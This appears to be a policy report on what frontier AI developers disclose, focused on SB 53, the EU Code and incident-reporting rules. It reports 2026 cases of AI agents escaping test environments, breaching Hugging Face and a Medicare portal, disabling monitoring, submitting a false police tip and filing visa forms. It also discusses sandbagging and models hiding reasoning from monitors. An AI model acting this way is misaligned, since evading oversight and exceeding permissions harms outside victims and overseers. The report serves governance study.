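Kolt and colleagues sort safety information into three categories, each with its own recipients.

| Category | What it includes | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Technical reports on current models; the design, data, computing power and goals of current and planned training runs; how people use the models | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests; incidents and near misses; evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons development | Government, other developers, independent experts |
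| Mitigations | Alignment techniques (ways of making a model behave as its developer intends); safeguards against misuse; monitoring; security and staff screening, including cases where these failed | Government, other developers, independent experts |

Under the proposal, information about development and deployment would go only to government because it has the most commercial value. A competitor can act on a warning about a dangerous capability without knowing how the other company built its model. Developers would receive such warnings only if they contributed their own.

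The most ambitious item in the table is the description of planned training runs, which would let a government know about a model before it exists. California's law has no equivalent. The EU Code of Practice comes closer, requiring a developer to outline how it intends to develop its model further over the next six months (reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*).

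Kolt and colleagues want a government recipient to have four qualities:

- Information security: it can protect highly sensitive information from theft and misuse.
- Technical competence: its staff can understand the reports and draw conclusions from them.
- Governance capacity: it has the resources and legal authority to respond.
- Independence: it has good reason to act systematically and impartially.

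All four are hard to find in one place. In California, companies file these reports through a secure portal run by the Office of Emergency Services, according to its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But that office can't sue a company that breaks the law. The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers, but the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that it needed many more technical staff. They wanted 100 people in its AI safety unit alone.

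Kolt and colleagues suggest sending different information to different agencies, so that a biosecurity agency gets the biological results and a cybersecurity agency gets the hacking results. Each report then goes to people who understand it, but an agency that sees only some of the reports could miss a risk that spans several fields.

Independent experts would fill gaps in the government's knowledge. They too would have to protect the information they receive. Kolt and colleagues want experts with a "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways someone could exploit a system.

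### Differential disclosure

Differential disclosure means giving each recipient only the information that it needs and can protect. In an incident report to competitors, for example, a developer would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's design, training methods, computing power and data. A developer can also tell only some agencies about a capability that could help someone make a weapon.

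*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) suggests two other ways to protect secrets. A developer can replace exact figures with a summary, such as the percentage change in computing power instead of the number of chips. It can also inform regulators immediately and the public after a short delay, which suits facts that soon lose their commercial value.

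It is hard to decide who should receive information about something that is both a capability and a safeguard. Alignment techniques are the main example. Training a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and a better product. If a developer shares its technique with competitors, their models may become safer, but the developer loses an advantage. If only the government learns of it, other companies may keep releasing models with a weakness the developer has already fixed.

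Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this overlap but don't offer a precise rule for dividing the information. Their own biosecurity examples show that the division can be awkward. They would give the list of biology data used in training only to government. Other developers and experts would hear about a decision to leave dangerous biology papers out of the training data, because it counts as a mitigation. But disclosing that decision also reveals something about the data the company did use.

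One way around this is to share a result without the details needed to reproduce it. A company could tell competitors that leaving a broad class of papers out of the training data weakened a dangerous capability, and by how much, without listing the papers. Competitors would then know the method is worth trying. This doesn't help with techniques whose value lies entirely in the details. For those, somebody has to decide whether the safety benefit of sharing them is worth the commercial loss.

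### The regular reports that the laws require

The California entries below follow AGORA's copy of SB 53, and the EU entries follow the Code.

| Report | Main contents | When it is due | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California safety framework | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities; safeguards; use of outside assessors; security of unreleased model weights; response to incidents; internal governance; risks from internal use | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days, with reasons | The public, with some redactions |
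| California transparency report | Release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions; from large developers, also summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | At or before the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public, with some redactions |
| California internal-use summary | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services |
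| EU safety framework | Risk tiers and the safeguards for each; when tests take place; who is responsible; a forecast of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | Final approval at least two weeks before a model goes on the market; to the AI Office within five business days of approval | AI Office in full; the public gets a summary if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| EU model report | The model's design and uses; test results; safeguards and their limits; why the risk is acceptable; outside evaluators' reports | By the time the model goes on the market; after material changes; generally every six months for the most capable models | AI Office in full, unless national security law forbids it; the public gets a summary if needed to assess or reduce risk |

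New York and Illinois require nearly the same three reports as California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes New York's frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's, but METR thinks New York requires more detailed frameworks.

California sets no minimum standard for the safeguards in a framework. A company has to describe its approach and then follow it, so it runs less legal risk if it promises little or writes vaguely. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make in implementing the law. In its transparency report, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold only has to publish basic facts about its model, none of which concern catastrophic risk.

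The EU model report is much more demanding. For every relevant test, a company must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection prevents the company from picking flattering examples. The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold, so the AI Office can later check whether any have occurred.

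The Code's timing rules are looser. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. People could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the Office sees detailed test results.

The EU and California also differ in what officials receive. In the EU, the AI Office gets the full report and the public gets a summary at most. In California, the framework and the transparency report are public, and companies don't have to send the state a fuller version, so officials learn no more from them than anyone else does. The internal-use summary is the only regular report that California requires for the government alone. Neither system provides a separate version for other developers, who have to rely on whatever is public.

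### Why internal use needs its own report

California requires a transparency report only when a company makes a model available to others, so it doesn't require one for a model that only the company's own staff use, however dangerous the model is.

A model can be available inside a company for weeks or months before the company announces it. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it.

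Internal use also carries risks that public use doesn't. Inside the company, a model may have access to training systems, model weights and the software that monitors its behavior. If the model sabotaged safety research or tampered with its successor's training, the damage could carry over into later models. Employees may also use versions without the usual safeguards, which makes misuse easier. Outside researchers can't look for these problems in a model they don't know exists.

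When outsiders do get access, they can find things the company missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

A quarterly report can come too late. If a company had filed its summary in mid-February 2026, the next would have been due in mid-May, more than a month after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Delaney and colleagues would keep the quarterly report as a backstop and add a full update within 14 days whenever a company starts using a system that seriously undermines its earlier argument for safety. A report on Mythos Preview would then have been due by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement.

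The EU's position on internal use is less clear. The Code's definition of "use" includes use by the developer itself, but METR points out that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. In any case, the model report isn't due until the model goes on the market.

California's law doesn't specify what an internal-use summary must contain. Delaney and colleagues propose a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe. The company would make one argument about a model that misbehaves on its own and another about an employee who misuses or steals it. Each argument would address whether the model or employee could do serious harm (means), would be inclined to (motive), and would have the chance despite the company's controls (opportunity).

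The argument that a model lacks the means to do harm weakens as models become more capable. The argument that it lacks the opportunity depends on access limits and monitoring, so a company has to keep testing those controls by attacking them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, but it is difficult to measure because a model may behave well only when it detects a test.

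Companies would report how much risk their internal use of AI adds beyond the risk from publicly available AI. This comparison makes sense for a single model, but the standard could weaken over time. Each public release raises the baseline, so a company could describe each increase in a long series as small even if the total was large.

Charnock and colleagues start from what a model does inside the company. They would include a publicly available model if, for example, it generates training data or helps to build the next model. Their questions are concrete:

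- Does the model work without human steering for minutes, hours or days?
- What share of the changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- Has the company tried to make the model fool its monitors?
- Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior are they?

A regulator could compare the answers from one quarter to the next and between companies, which is hard with summaries that each company writes in its own way. Publishing all the answers might do harm, though. If a company revealed that it was moving much of its computing power to internal research, its competitors might speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues would give figures like these only to regulators or to third parties bound by confidentiality agreements.

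The information about employees needs even more protection. Delaney and colleagues would put it in a separate confidential annex for the regulator, because details of staff vetting, access rules and monitoring would help a malicious insider get around these controls.

### One set of test results, four versions

Suppose a company tests a new model for biological risk by having people without specialist training use it to attempt harmless tasks that stand in for parts of dangerous work. With the model's safeguards switched off, they succeed in 42 of 100 attempts, compared with 28 of 100 for a similar group using the company's previous model.

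With the safeguards on, the model refuses almost every request, but testers find one trick that gets past the safeguards. The company fixes the weakness, then releases the model to everyone with its biology abilities restricted and gives full access only to researchers it has vetted.

| Version | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Full methods and results, samples of the model's answers, biology data used in training, the trick and the repair, release plans | Nothing for the biosecurity agency; other agencies get a summary |
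| Independent experts | Study design, the tasks, success rates, how testers got the best performance from the model, how the safeguards work | The model's design and training data; dangerous answers, unless an expert needs them to judge the test |
| Other developers | The general area of the capability, the size of the increase, the type of trick and how to defend against it | The exact tasks, the model's answers, the company's training methods |
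| Public | What the tests broadly measured, the overall finding, whether outsiders took part, the restrictions on access | The tasks, the answers and the trick |

In this case there are good reasons to give experts more information than other developers, although Kolt and colleagues would give both groups much the same. An expert has to see the tasks to judge whether they measure real danger, while another developer mainly needs to know what to look for in its own model.

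The public version can be short, but California requires a large developer's transparency report to summarize its assessment, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The conclusion has to be the same in all four versions. A company can leave out details that would help an attacker, but if it tells the government that the model crossed a danger threshold, it shouldn't tell the public that the risk is negligible. California's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

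Under the Code's rule on random samples, a report could include the dangerous material itself. A company can send the report through a secure channel chosen by the AI Office, but it can withhold only what national security law requires it to. The safety of the European version therefore depends heavily on how well the Office protects it.

### What makes a report usable

If the company in this example wrote that "testing found a modest increase in biological risk", nobody could check the claim or decide what to do about it.

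Readers first need to know the test conditions, because a score depends on whether the safeguards were on, which tools the model could use, how many attempts people had and how hard the testers worked to bring out the model's best performance. Delaney and colleagues want a technical annex with the prompts, the scoring rules and the scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). A company should also explain how it checked for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do.

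The uncertainty can change how readers interpret a result. The success rate in the example rose by 14 percentage points, but with only 100 separate attempts on each model, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 27 points. The true increase could be trivial or very large. The company may still be right to restrict access, but the agency should know that the decision was a precaution and that a larger study could change it.

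Some uncertainty comes from how a model was trained rather than from sample size. Delaney and colleagues describe how Anthropic accidentally trained some of its models, including Mythos Preview, on their written reasoning. Monitors read that reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and a model trained this way might learn to hide them. Anthropic said it didn't know how much the training had affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. A regulator who knows this can give less weight to tests that rely on that reasoning.

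A comparison with an earlier model shows whether the danger is growing, but only if the test conditions were the same. If the testers had given the new model better tools, some of the 14-point increase would have come from the tools. The EU Code also calls for comparisons with human performance where these make sense.

Finally, a report should state what the company decided and why. In the example, the company would give the threshold it set before the test, state whether the model crossed it, and explain how the result led to the restrictions. The Code requires companies to describe how they decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. An agency that sees only the scores can't tell whether the tests affected the release.

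Delaney and colleagues also want companies to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain why any tests are missing. METR, for example, explained in its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 that certain sabotage tests were unnecessary because the model had limited ability to carry out tasks by itself. Without an explanation like this, readers can't tell whether a test was left out deliberately or by mistake.

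A report can be short if little has changed since the last quarter. Delaney and colleagues would then let a company reaffirm its earlier argument and update a few figures, such as the number of security incidents and of people with access. They would reserve expensive new studies for a model much more capable than the last.

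## Which incidents to report, and how fast

Unlike regular reports, which are due on a schedule, incident reports depend on someone at the company deciding that an event fits a legal definition. The US state laws define incidents so narrowly that the best-known AI failure of 2026 didn't qualify.

### What the states count as an incident

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

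1. Someone gets into a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

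Illinois uses the same four categories almost word for word, and so does the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

The thresholds differ enough between categories that the results can look strange. If a model escapes its developer's control and someone breaks a wrist as a result, the developer has to report it, but if the model destroys $900 million of equipment and hurts nobody, the developer doesn't have to report it unless the model also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes. The second category doesn't cover that damage, because a catastrophic risk involves more than $1 billion in property damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

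The same gap can leave misuse unreported. If a terrorist group followed a model's expert advice and made a chemical weapon that killed ten people, the developer would not have to report it on the most natural reading of the rules. Nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, and ten deaths are too few to count as a catastrophe.

New York adds that a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage. A cyberattack that destroys $200 million of equipment and lowers the victim's market value by $5 billion therefore counts as $200 million in property damage.

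The fourth category is the hardest to apply. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The agents were doing ordinary internal work, so the exception for tests probably wouldn't apply. OpenAI would still have to decide whether they had used deception and whether the episode showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. Reasonable engineers could disagree about both, and the company makes the first judgment.

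The exception for tests applies only to the fourth category, so a developer still has to report a model that escapes during a test and injures someone. The exception also covers only tests designed to bring out deception, so it doesn't cover a test of a model's hacking skills.

### What the EU counts as a serious incident

The EU AI Act has two easily confused duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers report to the AI Office. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains only the Article 73 duty, so a frontier developer can't rely on it for Article 55 reporting.

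The Act defines a serious incident by its results. An AI system's failure has to lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, to the list of reportable incidents. For critical infrastructure incidents, a company needs only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, that its model was responsible, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

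This covers many more incidents than the American rule does. A single death is enough, whether or not anyone lost control of the model, and so is property damage far below $1 billion. But much depends on how "serious" is interpreted, and the law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

The EU doesn't require separate reports of near misses either. Under the Code, a company includes data on near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident it is already reporting.

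### The deadlines side by side

| Law | Event | First report due | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | When the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief |
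| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | When the developer discovers the risk |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | When the developer learns that its model was involved |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same |
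| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days | Same |

The law firm BCLP gives the two-day and five-day limits, and ALLAI gives the 15-day limit. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the ten-day limit for deaths.

A company has five days to report a hack but ten to report a death, possibly because a hack can spread while officials wait, whereas it may take longer to find out whether a model contributed to someone's death.

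The date a reporting period starts can matter more than its length. Suppose that on 1 March engineers find evidence in logs that a model out of control may have caused an injury, and on 12 March they confirm it. In New York and Illinois, the report would be due by 4 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 12 March and so has until 27 March. A regulator could answer that the company discovered it on 1 March and must report by 16 March. The newer New York and Illinois laws leave less room for this argument because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the period. From January 2027, a developer covered by all three laws will in practice work to the 72-hour limit.

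The 24-hour rule applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk, but most kinds of incident don't qualify as critical until someone has been killed or injured. If thieves stole a model's weights and threatened to use them in an attack the next day, the theft wouldn't yet be a critical safety incident, so the company wouldn't have to report it within 24 hours. Any sensible company would call the police anyway, but the law was presumably meant to require that call.

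A developer can give the urgent notice to whichever police force or public safety agency suits the emergency, instead of to the office that receives the other reports.

Short deadlines are workable if the first report can be short. The state laws mostly avoid the premature reports that the Frontier Model Forum warns about, because 72 hours is enough time to give a date, a brief description and the reason the event qualifies. But the laws are too lax after the first report. A developer that learns more may file an amended report, but none of the three laws requires it to.

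The EU has a better sequence. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes updates every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. The company has to report the chain of events, the harm, the model's role, the root cause and its response, but it doesn't need all the answers in the first week. Signatories also have to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, which the state laws don't require, and give users and other companies a way to report them.

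### The Hugging Face breach

The breach began when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to a later complaint by California's attorney general, cited in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the breach involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents were apparently after the answers to a cybersecurity test and that they accessed five customer datasets.

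The dates of the attack come from Fortune (2026), and most of the later dates come from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents carry out the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an autonomous AI agent but doesn't know whose it was. OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about the attack, unaware of its own role |
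| 19 July | OpenAI identifies a breach of its own internal systems and starts revoking credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to help revoke stolen credentials, hears that it already has, and realizes that the two incidents are the same |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a report on the incident |

Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. So for several days the police had a report of an attack whose source neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had identified.

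Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about ten days passed between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation. Almost all of the delay came before OpenAI understood what had happened, and it went public one day after making the connection. Even a 72-hour deadline running from 19 July would have given it until 22 July. As in the Philadelphia case, better monitoring would have helped more than a stricter deadline.

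California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could have applied, and its conditions are hard to judge.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have enacted his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours, even without an injury, if weights were stolen or a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face breach would have had a much better chance of qualifying than under SB 53, although companies would still have argued about the meaning of "demonstrably".

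OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organization GovAI. A cyberattack of this kind fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, so a report would have been due five days after OpenAI learned that its models were involved. It is less clear that the duty applied to models still in testing, because the AI Act excludes models used only for research before they reach the market.

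### Three slower disclosures

The Hugging Face breach had a victim that noticed and said so. Three other cases from 2026 came to light much later.

In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, part of the country's public health insurance system. The government didn't hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

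In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police through a website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, so it probably wasted little police time. The police still called it unacceptable that more than two months passed before they heard about it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The visa case had the longest delay, about five months from the first applications in May to Anthropic's notice to the State Department in October. Anthropic described the impact of its models' unintended actions as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. If Anthropic had known about the May applications sooner, it could have suspended access before the model submitted more in August.

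In all three cases, the body that most needed to know was the one whose website the model had used. The state laws don't require a developer to tell the victim, and they don't provide another reliable way for the victim to find out. California's office may pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, a list that doesn't include the Australian government or a city police force in Pennsylvania. New York's office can send reports to any other governmental entity.

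### Five events under four laws

Besides the four real cases, the table includes an invented one in which thieves copy the weights of a developer's best model and nobody is hurt. The three state laws share one column because their definitions are the same, although the New York and Illinois laws don't apply until January 2027. Except for California's view of the Hugging Face breach, the answers are interpretations of the legal texts, and no authority has ruled on them.

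| Event | California, New York, Illinois | What would make it reportable there | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No, according to California | A finding that the models deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased | Yes, within 5 days, if the duty covers models in testing |
| Medicare portal | Probably not | A patient comes to harm because of the breach | Possibly, within 5 days, if the breach was serious enough and the duty covers harm outside the EU |
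| False police tip | No | Someone is injured when police act on the tip, and the model is large enough for the law to cover | Probably not |
| Visa forms | No | The model hides the applications from Anthropic in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk | Probably not |
| Stolen weights, nobody hurt | No | Someone is injured as a result of the theft | Yes, within 5 days |

The last row is the hardest to defend. A company can shut down a misbehaving model on its own servers, but it can't recall a stolen copy. The thieves can remove the safeguards and use it for years. A government that learned of the theft within days could warn likely targets and try to recover the copy, but under the state laws it may not be told until the first injury.

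The false tip raises a different problem, because a small model may fall below the state laws' computing threshold. The developer of a cheap, widely used model could then have a serious incident without having to report it in any of the three states.

### General laws that may also apply

Some incidents trigger duties under laws written long before frontier AI. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) goes through the American laws.

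Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and describe its nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. Because the rule protects shareholders, materiality depends on the harm to the company. A near miss that alarms safety researchers may therefore be immaterial to a company the size of Google.

All 50 US states have laws on data breaches that expose certain kinds of personal information, and federal laws add duties in industries such as healthcare and finance. The details differ by state, but the duty generally falls on the company that suffers the breach. After the July attack, the first question would have been whether Hugging Face had to notify its customers. The company whose model did the damage may have no duties under these laws. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation similarly places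 the duty on the organization responsible for the personal data, which generally has 72 hours to notify its regulator.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about the safety of its products. This makes it riskier to advertise strong safeguards while hiding their failures, though it doesn't create a deadline for reporting. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions press reports from the end of September of a Commission probe into OpenAI and other developers.

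None of this covers a company that finds alarming behavior in a test when there has been no breach, no effect on investors and no injured consumer. Merken and Scarcella conclude that such a company may have no clear duty to tell the public. A federal bill, which its sponsor calls a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", would require reports of dangerous behavior such as attempts to evade human oversight.

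California is meanwhile trying to apply general laws to AI incidents after they happen. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. According to Xinhua, the suit relies on the state's ban on unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which deals with threats to rights that a whole community shares. Bonta is seeking court orders, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit.

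The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, of which it had made 27 public. The state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted documents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July.

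No court has tested these allegations. If the figures are right, the public had heard of about a third of the incidents, and the state needed an investigation to learn the total.

### Should near misses and tests count?

GovAI wants lawmakers to extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. People found out about the failures of 2026 from independent researchers, government evaluators, hacked companies and the developers themselves. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, so GovAI takes this as a sign that those laws have important gaps.

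The Frontier Model Forum replies, in effect, that a broad trigger would produce so many reports that officials would miss the ones that matter. It also warns against vague triggers, because each company will interpret them differently and the results won't be comparable.

The Forum is right about both dangers, but they are separate problems, because a trigger can be broad and still be clear. For example, "A model entered someone else's computer system without permission" covers many harmless events, but two engineers with the same logs would usually agree on whether it happened. The fourth category in the state laws is very narrow, but its exact scope is unclear.

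Even an honest company can read an unclear rule in its own favor, much as companies learned to use the exemption for encrypted data in breach laws. US law requires car makers to send regulators early warnings of possible defects, including claims of death and injury. In *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that a lack of detailed guidance left manufacturers with wide discretion over what they reported. Honda failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury over 11 years and paid a $70 million fine. It blamed data entry and coding errors and its own overly narrow reading of what counted as a written notice.

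The half of GovAI's proposal that covers tests is more awkward, because developers provoke bad behavior on purpose when they test. If they had to report every instance, the developer with the most thorough tests would look the most dangerous.

A better dividing line is whether the effects stayed inside the test. If an agent attacks a dummy server as part of a test, the developer doesn't need to notify anyone outside. But the developer should report an attack on a real company's server, because the purpose of the test matters little to the victim. All four real cases are reportable by this standard, because in each a model acted on a live system that belonged to someone else.

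OpenAI itself asked for something similar a month after the breach (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents, which it defined as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major lab to call for changes to the law.

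The word "could" makes this a near-miss rule, since the conduct doesn't have to succeed. The rule is otherwise closely tailored to the July breach. It wouldn't cover the police tip or the visa forms, which involved no confidential information, or agents that switch off their own developer's monitoring.

California doesn't appear to have acted on the request. In a report published on 10 November, Ziosi and her coauthors wrote that the state still needed, among other things, to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The attorney general's suit six days later relied on general business law.

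If the legislature takes this up, it could combine several clear triggers and drop the judgment about catastrophic risk. The first row below is OpenAI's proposal, and the others follow from the cases in this section.

| Trigger | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct that could get past an outsider's security and expose confidential information | Hugging Face, probably Medicare | The police tip, the visa forms, disabled monitoring, stolen weights |
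| A model acts on a live outside system in a way its developer did not authorize | All four real cases | Disabled monitoring, stolen weights |
| A model disables or evades monitoring, except in a test for that behavior | The agents that OpenAI reported in October | Misbehavior in full view of the monitors |
| Someone takes model weights without permission | The invented theft | Anything a model does by itself |

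The Forum's worry about volume still needs an answer. If AI incidents followed the pattern in the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, about 820 of every 1,000 would do no harm and fewer than ten would do major harm. Asking only about major harm would save an agency from reading 1,000 reports but leave it with fewer than ten cases to learn from.

Incident reports should be easier to manage for AI than for hospitals, because very few companies would have to file them. Suppose six developers each had 80 incidents a year, a figure taken from the complaint against OpenAI. An agency would receive 480 short notices a year, or about nine a week. A small team could read those and ask for more detail on the worrying ones. The number could grow quickly as companies run more agents, so a law might let developers group similar minor events into one monthly notice, while keeping the 72-hour deadline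 for events that affect anyone outside the company.

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, which should provide better figures. If the first summary includes almost no incidents, after a year in which OpenAI alone allegedly lost control of its agents more than 80 times, it will be hard to argue that the current definition is too broad.

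## Preparing an incident report inside the company

In the 2026 cases, most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew of anything to report. Once engineers know, they have to secure the evidence before it disappears, and someone has to decide within hours whether a legal reporting period has already started. A company that works out its procedure during its first emergency will probably miss a deadline or send a notice it later has to correct.

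*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* is the most complete official guide to this work. NIST (the federal standards institute), the NSA and CISA (the government's cybersecurity agency) issued these voluntary practices on 16 October 2026. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. The guide is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

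### The October 2026 practices

The guide defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricks the agent, for example with commands hidden in a web page, the guide treats the agent's actions as instructed, so they don't count. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

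The federal definition covers far more than the state laws do. A company could require its staff to record everything that fits it and then check each record against those laws. Its lawyers would then see the borderline cases, not only those that an engineer already thought were illegal to hide.

The guide lists ten practices in five stages. The examples for the last four stages follow Hoefer and Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

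| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff readiness | Give agents only the access they need; send their network traffic through a monitored gateway; run drills; give outsiders a way to report incidents |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity; 4. Test and protect the monitors | Don't rely only on AI systems to watch other AI systems |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyze evidence; 6. Stop the activity | Reconstruct what the agents did; keep tamper-resistant logs |
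| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before restarting | Executives decide whether to restart, once they know the risks |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Inform the public | Use the channels to NIST, the NSA and CISA for incidents and near misses |

The guide says companies should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their security. It also says companies should work with the affected party, which the state laws don't require. Its main gap is that it doesn't include severity scores, which the agencies list as future work. Companies should score their incidents, so for now each one has to create its own scale.

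### Detecting an event

AI companies run so many agents that people can't read everything the agents do. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. Checking those 1,000 false alarms at five minutes each would take ten people working full time. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that companies therefore rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, as Johnson reports.

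These monitors miss things. According to Johnson, many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from test environments over the summer of 2026. Agents can also switch a monitor off, as OpenAI's agents did. Both failures are hard to spot because the dashboard looks the same whether the monitor failed or there was nothing to report.

Monitoring may be failing if someone outside the company complains about something that set off no alarm, or if a monitor's usual false alarms suddenly stop. Engineers can test the system by staging a harmless violation every week and checking whether the alert reaches the person on duty. The Frontier Model Forum suggests pairing automated monitoring with manual review. Having a person read even a small random sample of unflagged activity would give the company some idea of how much its monitors miss.

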